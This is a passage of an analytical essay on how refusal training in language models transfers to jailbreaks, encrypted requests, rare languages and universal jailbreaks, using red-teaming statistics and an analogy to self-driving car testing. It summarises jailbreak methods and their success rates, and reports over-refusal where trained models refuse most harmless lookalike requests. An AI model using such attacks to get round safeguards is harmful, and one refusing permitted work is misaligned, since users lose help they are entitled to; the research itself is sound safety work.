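In these old models, refusal of plain requests was a poor predictor of refusal of altered ones. Qwen1.5 14B answered one plain request harmfully and Llama 3 8B answered 30, yet Qwen failed on the jailbreaks five times as often as Llama. Size does not explain the difference, because a Qwen1.5 model half as large failed on the jailbreaks at almost the same rate (39.35%).

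Claude 3 Haiku's result could mean that its refusals transferred almost perfectly, but there are two other possible explanations. These kinds of jailbreak had already been published, so Anthropic may have trained against them. The model may also have refused any request in those forms, as an earlier Claude did in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Mou and colleagues cannot rule this out because they did not put harmless requests into the same forms. The rates also depend on which model judges the answers. For one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, the share counted as harmful ranged from 15% to 39% across four judging models.

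Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, came closer to a matched comparison. They asked five models to decode encrypted text, both harmless passages and harmful requests. Decoding has only one right answer, so a model's score on the harmless passages indicates how much of the harmful text it could have read. The table covers the two strongest models and the three codes they could read. The partial score, from 0 to 1, measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct wording.

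| Model and code | Harmless text decoded exactly | Harmful requests decoded exactly | Partial score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first letter code | 99% | 64% | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second letter code | 90% | 58% | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Morse code | 95% | 61% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, first letter code | 90% | 76% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o, second letter code | 17% | 4% | 0.24 |
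| GPT-4o, Morse code | 86% | 86% | 0.95 |

In all three codes, Claude decoded about a third fewer harmful requests than harmless texts. In two of them, its partial score was hardly higher than its exact score, which suggests that it usually either decoded a request perfectly or refused. Its refusals apparently carried over to coded text in about one case in three. In the second letter code, the high partial score suggests near misses instead of refusals. Near misses also explain GPT-4o's lower score on harmful requests in the first letter code. On Morse code, GPT-4o treated harmful and harmless text alike.

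Decoding a harmful request does not fulfill it, and Maskey and colleagues regard a refusal to decode as over-refusal. They also did not ask the models to copy out the same requests in plain English. Their figures therefore show that some of Claude's caution carried over to the coded text, but not how much was lost.

In the same experiment, every model failed to read a fourth code, which Maskey and colleagues class as easy. Claude decoded 1% of the harmless texts written in it. They say this is because the code is rare in pretraining data and turns a text into nearly eight times as many tokens, and they conclude that models can read only the codes that are common in pretraining data. If so, decoding skill did not transfer to an unfamiliar code either. Claude could read Morse code because its pretraining had covered it. Its success therefore reflects a difference in coverage between the two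 kinds of training and isn't evidence that skill inherently generalises better.

### Languages outside the safety data

Languages allow a similar comparison, because testers can count incoherent answers separately from harmful ones. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training models on another model's responses to protect them against jailbreaks in several languages. The training data left out Swahili and Javanese. Before the training, Qwen3-8B gave invalid answers 87% of the time in Swahili and 7.6% in Javanese. Afterwards, its invalid answers fell by about 10% while its harmful answers rose.

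This looks like the asymmetry that Wei and colleagues proposed, since fluency spread to new languages and refusal did not keep up. But in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fluency and refusal improved together. Its invalid answers in Javanese halved, and jailbreaks in the two languages succeeded 3% less often. The same training produced opposite results in two models of the same size, perhaps because one model already understood the languages better than the other.

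The Qwen result is also weak evidence about good safety training, because this training made both models less safe in more common languages too. The effect that spread to Swahili and Javanese may have been this loss of safety.

Further training can close some of the gap. According to *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), Deng and colleagues studied 30 languages in 2024 and found that harmful answers were more common in the lower-resource ones, and that fine-tuning was an effective remedy.

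### What wider training adds

Narrow safety training can make a model less safe in neighbouring cases. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to teach a model to refuse harmful requests in some categories of incomplete prompt. Most of the categories left out of the training became easier to jailbreak. Safety improved more on complete prompts, which were not the target, than on incomplete ones. The suggested explanation is that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's habit of continuing a text coherently. More examples with the same abrupt answers might not resolve this conflict between competing objectives.

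Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, tested the effect of training on more kinds of attack. They trained a filter, a separate model that labels each request safe or unsafe, rather than training a chat model to refuse. An automated attacker supplied disguised requests from a pool of strategies that grew from 50 to 200. The researchers kept several families of attack out of training, distinguishing the families by how they work rather than by their wording. They also removed from the test any attack strategy or request that closely matched something used in training.

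The filter missed 54% of attacks from the excluded families when the pool held 50 strategies, and 26% when it held 200. A filter with a fixed pool of 50 missed 49% at the end, so longer training on the same strategies explains little of the improvement. A third filter missed 38%. Its pool also grew, but its attacker did not use feedback from the filter to update the pool. Variety therefore helped with attacks absent from training, and it helped more when the attacker concentrated on the filter's current weaknesses.

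But a 26% miss rate is still far too high for dangerous requests. Quadrupling the pool of strategies roughly halved the misses. If that pace continued, reaching 1% would take about 100,000 strategies. Two points cannot establish a trend, and the miss rate might fall faster or stop falling, but the estimate gives a rough idea of how many strategies training could need to cover if transfer does not improve.

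Training ran for 20 rounds of 500 examples each, and only 1,000 of the 10,000 examples were harmful. Half of the 9,000 harmless examples were disguised in the same ways as the attacks. When the harmless examples were not disguised, the filter passed 59% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 80% in the full version. With no harmless examples at all, it passed 25%. Both changes made it catch more attacks, probably because it was treating strangeness as a sign of harm. Such a filter would seem to transfer well in any test with only harmful requests.

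Unfamiliar attacks may also be variations or combinations of familiar strategies. Qi and colleagues' attacker could arrange 200 strategies into about eight million sequences of up to three, but a filter that learned to recognise each strategy separately would have only 200 to learn. When the attacker could only vary and combine its first 50 strategies, it succeeded on 52% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 78% when it could also collect new ideas from outside. Much of its success therefore came from the original strategies, but a defence that covered only those would still have missed some of the attacks that used new ideas.

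### Volume against variety

Training sets with more examples usually also contain more kinds of example, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Qi and colleagues compared filters trained on the same number of examples, using nine public tests of harmful requests. When the attacker generated examples during training from a fixed pool of 100 strategies, the filter missed 9.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 7.5% for a fixed pool of 200. Doubling the variety removed nearly a quarter of the misses without more examples. But a filter trained on examples prepared in advance from 200 strategies missed 10.4%, so variety was less useful when the examples were not adapted to the filter's mistakes.

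Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, found nearly the opposite for chat models' own refusals. They left the weights of five open-weight models unchanged and learned only how strongly to amplify or weaken some of the models' *attention heads*, components that move information between parts of a text. Each training set was half harmful and half harmless examples. They then tested the models on plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. The table gives averages for the five models.

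| Harmful training examples | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused because they sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 3.6% | 10.3% |
| 15 jailbreaks from automated search | 2.8% | 11.4% |
| 15 jailbreaks written by people | 1.7% | 11.1% |
| 5 of each kind | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| 20 of each kind | 0.95% | 13.0% |

Training on plain requests alone worked about as well as training on all three kinds. The 0.14 percentage point difference is no larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same training. Training on fifteen jailbreaks written by people worked better than training on a mixture of the same size. Quadrupling the number of examples in the mixture removed nearly three quarters of the remaining failures. In this experiment, the number and choice of examples mattered more than how many kinds they covered.

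The models also became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. By the bell-curve measure of separation introduced earlier, they improved from about 1.9 to 3.1 after training on 15 plain requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15 harmful examples of mixed kinds had a very different effect. It brought failures down to 3.9%, but the models then refused 82% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, and the separation fell to about 0.9. They also answered only 25% of ordinary requests. A report of their attack success rate alone would have presented this collapse as excellent transfer. (The fine-tuning settings may have been too aggressive for so few examples.)

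The two experiments may have reached different results because they had different starting points. Obidov and colleagues strengthened an existing response in chat models that already refused 90% of plain harmful requests, and a few examples of almost any kind could be enough for that. Qi and colleagues' filter had to learn to detect the harmful request behind each disguise from the text, so examples of more disguises helped. The attacks also differed. Most of the jailbreaks in Obidov and colleagues' main test were fixed in advance, whereas Qi and colleagues used attack families chosen to differ from everything in the training.

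Models refused less reliably when the attacker could adapt to their responses. Obidov and colleagues took the models trained on 15 plain requests and ran two automated attacks that searched them directly for weaknesses. The models failed on 14.8% of these requests, compared with about 5% when the same two kinds of attack came from a fixed set. Training against a changing attacker does not remove the problem. Qi and colleagues tested four chat models that other researchers had trained this way, and their own attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of the requests, with up to 60 tries at each. Allowing that many tries gives a higher success rate than a single attempt would, but two of the four models gave way after fewer than seven tries on average.

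### Unrecognised harm and ignored harm

If a model recognises the harm in a share r of the harmful requests it understands, and answers a share c of those regardless, then

1 − q = (1 − r) + r × c

The first term counts harmful requests that the model does not recognise as harmful, and the second counts those it recognises but does not refuse. The difference affects how many examples are needed, because a model with a low r has to learn what harm looks like in each unfamiliar form, while one with a high c already recognises the harm and may need only a stronger connection between recognition and refusal.

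Some models include a warning in their harmful answers. Mou and colleagues sorted the harmful answers of five models by whether they came with an ethical or legal warning. The share that did was 53% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 32% and 49% for the other four. A warning is reasonable evidence that the model had recognised a problem, although it could also be a stock phrase. The absence of a warning is little evidence that the model missed the problem, because a model can recognise harm without mentioning it. So the models probably recognised the harm in at least a third to a half of these failures.

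The effect of the reminder supports the same conclusion. Telling the 13 models that they were AI assistants reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks from 23.5% to 13.6% on average. The reminder contained no examples or information about harm, so the models must already have been able to refuse many of these requests. Based on a small number of examples, Mou and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak draws a model's attention away from the request and towards the text around it.

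Obidov and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their method can strengthen or weaken a model's existing signals without changing the weights that produce them. After training on only 15 plain requests, the failure rate fell from 28.8% to 3.6%. The models therefore seem to have had enough information to refuse in about seven eighths of the original failures. This supports the view that safe behaviour can be taught with few examples, at least for jailbreaks written in a language the model handles well.

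Recognition can fail too, as it did with the encrypted texts. Maskey and colleagues added Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, to GPT-4o. When the classifier checked only the encrypted input, GPT-4o still decoded 41% of harmful requests exactly, almost the same as the 42% without a filter. When it also checked the decoded output, the figure fell to 5%, and GPT-4o decoded as much harmless text as before. This suggests that the classifier could detect harm in decoded text but could not read the encrypted version. When GPT-4o checked its own output instead, it released only 6% of the harmful requests. Checking the output can therefore replace training examples for many unfamiliar forms of request, provided the checker can read the output.

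Recognising harm is sometimes harder for models than refusing it, although Millidge's argument would suggest the opposite. Mou and colleagues also asked the models to choose the safer of two answers to a harmful request, and to judge whether a single answer was safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo had refused every plain request, yet it chose wrongly 21% of the time and misjudged 11% of single answers. Llama 3 8B chose wrongly 66% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Three worked examples cut its errors to 23%, so much of the problem was unfamiliarity with the task. Models can apparently learn to refuse without learning to explain or apply the same judgement elsewhere. Such refusal is more likely to depend on the form of the request.

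Both causes seem to operate together in rare languages, where Aziz and colleagues found a weaker signal of harm. Training that strengthened the response to a signal could help in every language at once, as it did for the jailbreaks in Obidov and colleagues' experiment. It would help less in languages where the signal is faint, and those are the languages in which a developer is most likely to need examples.

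## What red-teaming results say about the remaining failures

Developers can turn each failure that red-teamers find into a training example. If a model has a limited number of kinds of failure, red-teamers will eventually find nearly all of them. If the failures form a long tail, every round of red-teaming will find new ones, and the number of examples needed will depend on how strict the standard is. Red-teaming results are some evidence about which is true, but only for attackers who search the way the red-teamers do.

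### Reading a yield curve

The slope of a yield curve is the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of failure. Suppose a model has 100 equally common kinds of failure, and each attempt exposes one at random. Searchers will find about 63 kinds in the first 100 attempts and 99 in the first 500, after which the curve is almost flat. If the kinds follow the 1/i² pattern instead, searchers will find about 1.38√n kinds in n attempts, or 138 after 10,000 attempts and 276 after 40,000. This curve also bends, but it never levels off, because doubling the number of kinds found always takes four times as many attempts.

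Testers can estimate the slope with the *Good–Turing estimate*, described earlier, which divides the number of kinds seen only once by the sample size. In the invented example below, testers send 1,000 random harmful requests to each of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 | 40 |
| Distinct kinds of failure | 5 | 30 |
| Kinds seen only once | 1 | 24 |
| Estimated chance that the next request reveals a new kind | 0.1% | 2.4% |

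Models A and B both have an attack success rate of 4%. If their developers fixed every kind of failure found so far and changed nothing else, attacks would still succeed about 0.1% of the time against model A and about 2.4% against model B. Model A needs examples of a few common failures, while model B has many rare ones.

The estimate works because a kind with probability p appears exactly once in n attempts with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives its expected contribution to the estimate, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Its contribution to the expected missing mass is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost the same when p is small. The actual missing mass can differ from its expected value, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that the chance of it being higher by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). For 10,000 attempts and a margin of two percentage points, that chance is less than 2%.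 The limit is useful for failure rates of a few percent, but not for rates of one in a million.

Each search method finds new failures at its own rate, and that rate changes as the search continues. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes an algorithm that requests items from several sources and estimates the chance that each source's next item will be new. A red team could make the same estimate for each of its methods and switch to another when one stops producing new failures.

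If testers find no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. At that confidence, a thousand attempts without a failure show that the rate is below 0.3%, and it would take about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

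When a test finds no errors, software testers can still put an upper limit on the chance of seeing one. They sort the program's behaviour into kinds, such as the path that each input takes through the code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a new error would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing an error is at most the chance of seeing anything new. Applying this to a language model would require an agreed way to sort its answers into kinds, which is much harder than recording a path through code.

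### A yield curve from real failures

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) published counts that allow a rough calculation of this kind. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from a public data set and collected 64 answers to each from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was harmful.

| Harmful answers out of 64 | Prompts |
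|---|---|
| None | 2,607 |
| Some, but under 5% | 741 |
| 5–10% | 502 |
| 10–20% | 339 |
| 20–40% | 370 |
| 40–80% | 321 |
| 80% or more, but not all | 115 |
| All | 5 |

One answer to each prompt would have exposed roughly 500 prompts that can produce harm, while 64 answers to each exposed 2,393. About 466 of those prompts produced a harmful answer exactly once, so by the Good–Turing method, a 65th answer to each prompt would expose about seven more (466/64). The total was therefore still rising after 64 answers, though much more slowly than at the start.

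Errors by the judges could explain some of that rise. If the judges wrongly called one answer in 400 harmful, those errors alone would produce about as many failures seen only once as Gupta and colleagues found. Good–Turing estimates are especially sensitive to such errors because a mistaken label usually looks like a failure that happened once.

The shape of the curve also depends on what counts as a distinct failure. If each prompt counts separately, another 5,000 prompts from the same source would probably expose about 2,400 more failures, and the curve would be a straight line. If prompts that exploit the same weakness count as one failure, the curve might flatten quickly. The second method is more relevant to training, because one example may be enough to fix the model's responses to many similar prompts. However, it requires knowing which prompts share a weakness.

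### When searchers learn from their results

Both the Good–Turing estimate and the 3/n rule assume that every attempt is a random draw from the same source. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts breaks this assumption. For example, a lock with three dials of 100 numbers each has a million combinations, so someone who tries them at random will need a million attempts on average. After 1,000 failures, the 3/n rule gives a random combination less than a 0.3% chance of opening the lock, which is correct. But someone who can hear a click when a dial is right can solve one dial at a time and will need only about 300 attempts.

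Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared finding bugs with *fuzzers*, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs, to finding species in a rainforest. Ecologists use the species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. In trials on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of running time, estimates of this kind were reasonably accurate even though the fuzzer adapted to its results.

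Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for random testing substantially understated the risk from an adaptive fuzzer, because its chance of finding a particular error rises as it learns. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop testing when reaching the acceptable risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposed estimators that correct for this bias, but the correction depends on how the fuzzer searches, and nobody can specify in advance how a human attacker will.

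Human red-teaming attempts also aren't independent of each other. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 paid online workers in the United States. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Some workers filled in the same template repeatedly because the pay rewarded quantity, so the dataset contained far fewer different ideas than attacks.

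The workers reported success in about 35% of attacks, but reviewers often disagreed about what counted as success. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers sort 1,000 attacks into 20 topics, the reviewers put many under "Other". The collection contained no attacks on the models' ability to write code, even though the models had learned from code. The researchers' own informal tests had also turned up a successful type of attack that did not appear in the data, so even a perfectly flat yield curve for the workers would not have shown that they had found every type of failure.

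### Forecasting the worst request

Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst request is to get a harmful answer by extrapolating from the requests most likely to get one in a small test. They assume that the attacker does not adapt.

If Q(n) is the highest chance to expect among n requests, the forecast assumes that

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from fitting the ten highest chances in the test. With invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third. The formula shrinks it by a third again for every further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a chance of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

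Jones and colleagues tested this on AI-written requests about 19 dangerous substances. In one set of tests, they predicted how many requests would exceed a given level of risk when too few had done so in a smaller test to count reliably. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. A simpler method that extrapolated from the whole range of requests, including the ordinary ones, was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more. A model's behaviour on typical requests was therefore a very poor guide to its rarest failures, as would be expected with a long tail.

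Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed search budget on many requests from a cheap AI attacker or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% if they had always picked the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

These tests covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the forecasts were based on. Popular chatbots receive billions of requests, so forecasting their failures would require extrapolating much further.

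### Universal jailbreaks by count and cost

Most of the results above concern single requests, which matter less than universal jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues compared four leading models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California. They assembled candidate jailbreaks from 67 known techniques and tested them on requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They counted a candidate as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

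| Model | Universal among 1,000 random candidates | Universal among 500 chosen with expert guidance | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. A limit derived from random attempts would therefore badly understate how often an expert could make these models fail. The table may also undercount their failures, because the automated judge missed about 24% of the harmful answers that people identified in a validation sample.

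None of the 1,000 random candidates was universal against Claude or GPT, so by the 3/n rule, fewer than 0.3% of all candidates are likely to be. But the techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3% of that is more than 300,000, so the test cannot rule out a large number of undiscovered jailbreaks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test does show that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would probably take many attempts, but Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that learn from a model's responses.

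A count of 385 does not mean that Grok has 385 separate weaknesses. To estimate costs, Timm and colleagues also calculated an effective number of distinct jailbreaks. They measured the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique common to all candidates. For m equally successful jailbreaks with the same overlap r between every pair, their formula becomes

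effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Ten jailbreaks count as ten if they have nothing in common, but as about 1.8 if their overlap is one half. A developer might fix many overlapping jailbreaks with a few training examples. However, a shared technique is only a rough sign that two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness.

Timm and colleagues also asked whether the experts had found new weaknesses or only exploited known ones better. They ranked the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini by average success rate, once for random attacks and once for expert attacks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that the experts were improving attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

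If this is right, the failures found at random are a fair guide to where a developer needs more examples, even though they greatly understate how often an expert will succeed. But some agreement was likely anyway, because both sets of attacks used the same techniques. The experts could also have found new weaknesses within a domain without lowering the correlation, because it compares whole domains.

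### Whether developers buy protection one domain at a time

Several results suggest that refusal often transfers poorly between domains, so safety work on biological weapons may not protect a model against requests about chemical ones. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. The estimated cost of finding and confirming a universal jailbreak in biology was over $14,000 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini, but in the other four domains it was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini.

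The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, using a publicly known attack. For another system, released six months later, they needed over seven hours and had to develop a new attack. Even so, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

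Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to the company's investment in the biological requests.

This thirtyfold gap is strong evidence that the whole system's protection did not spread to other topics, but it is weaker evidence about training. Companies often surround a model with separate filters that check requests and answers, and developers may build a filter to catch only biological weapons content. The system would then show the same gap whether the model's own refusals transferred well or badly.

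Developers may also choose to protect some domains less. The UK AI Security Institute points out that misuse is easier to block without blocking legitimate work when few harmless requests resemble it. A company may accept more failures in cybersecurity because its customers need help with similar tasks. The difference between domains would then come from the required failure rate, which fits the view that only the standard differs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test the same model in each domain with its filters off and at the same rate of over-refusal.

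General capability does not seem to provide this protection by itself. The institute compared models' scores on a set of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. A linear fit to the science scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies noted a slight tendency for more capable models to be more resistant, but the differences were small compared with the fortyfold increase in effort between the institute's two systems.

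Capability may still matter when safety training stays the same. In the experiments by Ganguli and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The other types of model showed no such trend. Greater capability may therefore make safety training more effective, but the institute's comparison could hide this effect because it includes models whose developers put very different amounts of effort into safety.

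### Newer models and single failures

In late 2026, some of the newest models still failed on a few percent of individual attacks. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests how well safeguards resist jailbreaks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. The table shows the chance that a single attempt will succeed against each of three models from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
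|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in an earlier GPT model. An attack that works on a tenth of the requests in a domain raises the average success rate but falls far short of the 75% that FAR.AI required for a universal jailbreak. All three models failed more often on biology than on chemistry, the reverse of the earlier tests. The two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty, so this reversal is not good evidence that biology has become the weaker domain.

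Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In one set of results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 people succeeded, with an average of 133 breaks each. Most of these breaks were probably repeats, since a person who finds an attack that works can use it again. The number of breaks therefore shows how exposed the models were, but not how many kinds of failure they had. In the competition from 16 to 27 November, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

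Comparisons of refusals also depend on whether they test the model alone or the model with its filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines five tests and gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters. It tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, on the reasoning that a determined attacker could remove them. This is a sensible way to compare the risks users face, but the open-weight results are more useful for judging how well refusal training transfers, because the model has to refuse on its own.

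### Training on the failures found

Finding many failures helps training only if the model learns the right lesson from them. Gupta and colleagues tested this with the prompts that had sometimes, but not always, produced harmful answers. They ranked these prompts by how often they produced harmful answers and trained the model on the top half (1,194 prompts), pairing each with one of the model's own safe answers. For comparison, they trained another copy on a random half. They then repeated both runs, adding an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

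The last column gives the bell-curve measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Training | Jailbreaks answered harmfully | Harmless lookalikes refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 2.0 |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.0 |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 1.1 |
| Hardest half and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.7 |
| Random half and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.9 |

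Training reduced harmful answers in every case, but by this measure it never made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The model mostly became more cautious about anything that looked like a jailbreak. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Its separation fell from 1.9 to 1.4 even when harmless prompts made up half of the training data.

When the training included harmless prompts, using the hardest half left fewer harmful answers than using the random half but caused many more false refusals. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier prompts in the random half may have helped the model learn finer distinctions. They propose that future work select failures by severity and variety as well as frequency, since a prompt that produces many different harmful answers may expose a broader weakness than one that keeps producing the same answer.

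## What self-driving cars show about rare cases

Computers learned to drive in ordinary conditions years before anyone let them drive alone. In 2016, the developer with the most self-driving miles had logged about 1.3 million, according to GlobalSpec. Seven years later, Waymo (2023), owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced its first million miles with nobody behind the wheel.

A supervised car can make a serious mistake every few thousand miles and still be useful, as long as the person in the driver's seat notices. Without that person, the software has to handle every situation on the road. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that removing the driver greatly expands what safety requires, especially in an open world where nobody can list the hazards in advance. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *ICSE keynote* (2022), Koopman, an engineer at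 Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that developers had concentrated for decades on making the technology work well enough in everyday situations, but that safety also depends on rare events with severe consequences.

The required failure rate is very low. American roads have about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving, or about one death for every nine million ten-mile trips.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

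In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they met this standard. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the 3/n rule applies, so showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is below p takes about 3/p miles without a death. If p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about twelve and a half years.

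A single death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing the original test by completing 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

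One objection, raised in a post on an engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, is that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Engineers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so they start with some confidence in it. Suppose a car either almost never kills anyone or is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. After 100 million miles without a death, an engineer who began 50% confident in the safer possibility should be about 75% confident, and one who began 90% confident should be about 96% confident. By the post's own account, strong claims remain hard to prove, because the conclusion depends heavily on how much confidence engineers can justify beforehand.

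The calculation also assumes that the car does not change during the test. Developers often update their software, and an update can introduce a fault that was not present during the earlier miles.

### Why more miles may not find the problems

Test miles also give engineers a chance to find and fix faults. Koopman (2018) used two hypothetical cars to show that this can work well or hardly at all, depending on how the rare cases are distributed. Both cars meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles and drive a billion miles in testing.

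| | Car with few kinds of surprise | Car with many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | Far longer, if the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |

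Each car meets about 1,000 surprises in the test, so counting them would not tell the cars apart. But about 990 of the second car's surprises are of kinds it meets only once, so by the Good–Turing estimate, 99% of its future surprises will also be new. Halving its rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing.

In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work if surprises have a heavy tail. Engineers can do better by using the cases they have seen to imagine wider classes of unusual situations, an attempt to increase transfer. We can be less sure that real roads resemble the second car. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that applied the idea to the real world.

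Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are rare and driving situations vary in very many ways, so developers struggle to train systems on the few events they have. They expect the same difficulty in medical diagnosis and aerospace.

Some arithmetic shows why rare events provide little training signal per mile. If a dangerous event occurs once in a million miles, a car that always mishandles it does only a millionth worse on an average taken over all miles, so training that improves the average has almost no reason to correct it. Measuring the problem is also slow. An estimate of the event's probability p from n random miles has a typical relative error of about

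1/√(np)

An error of 10% therefore requires 100/p miles, which is 100 million miles for an event that occurs once in a million.

### What engineers did about rare cases

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter a once-in-ten-million-mile situation about once in 800 years. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in spring 2026, encounters one every two or three weeks. After one car handles such a situation badly, developers can search the fleet's driving records for similar cases and use them in training and tests. This works best for the first of Koopman's cars, because the records contain several examples of each kind of surprise.

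Engineers can simulate dangerous events rather than wait for them, but they first have to decide what counts as a failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. Whether that is correct depends on who is nearby and how people value the outcomes, so the paper uses a continuous measure of danger, such as the shortest time to a collision, instead of strictly dividing driving into correct and incorrect. It then estimates how often ordinary traffic would push a car past a chosen limit.

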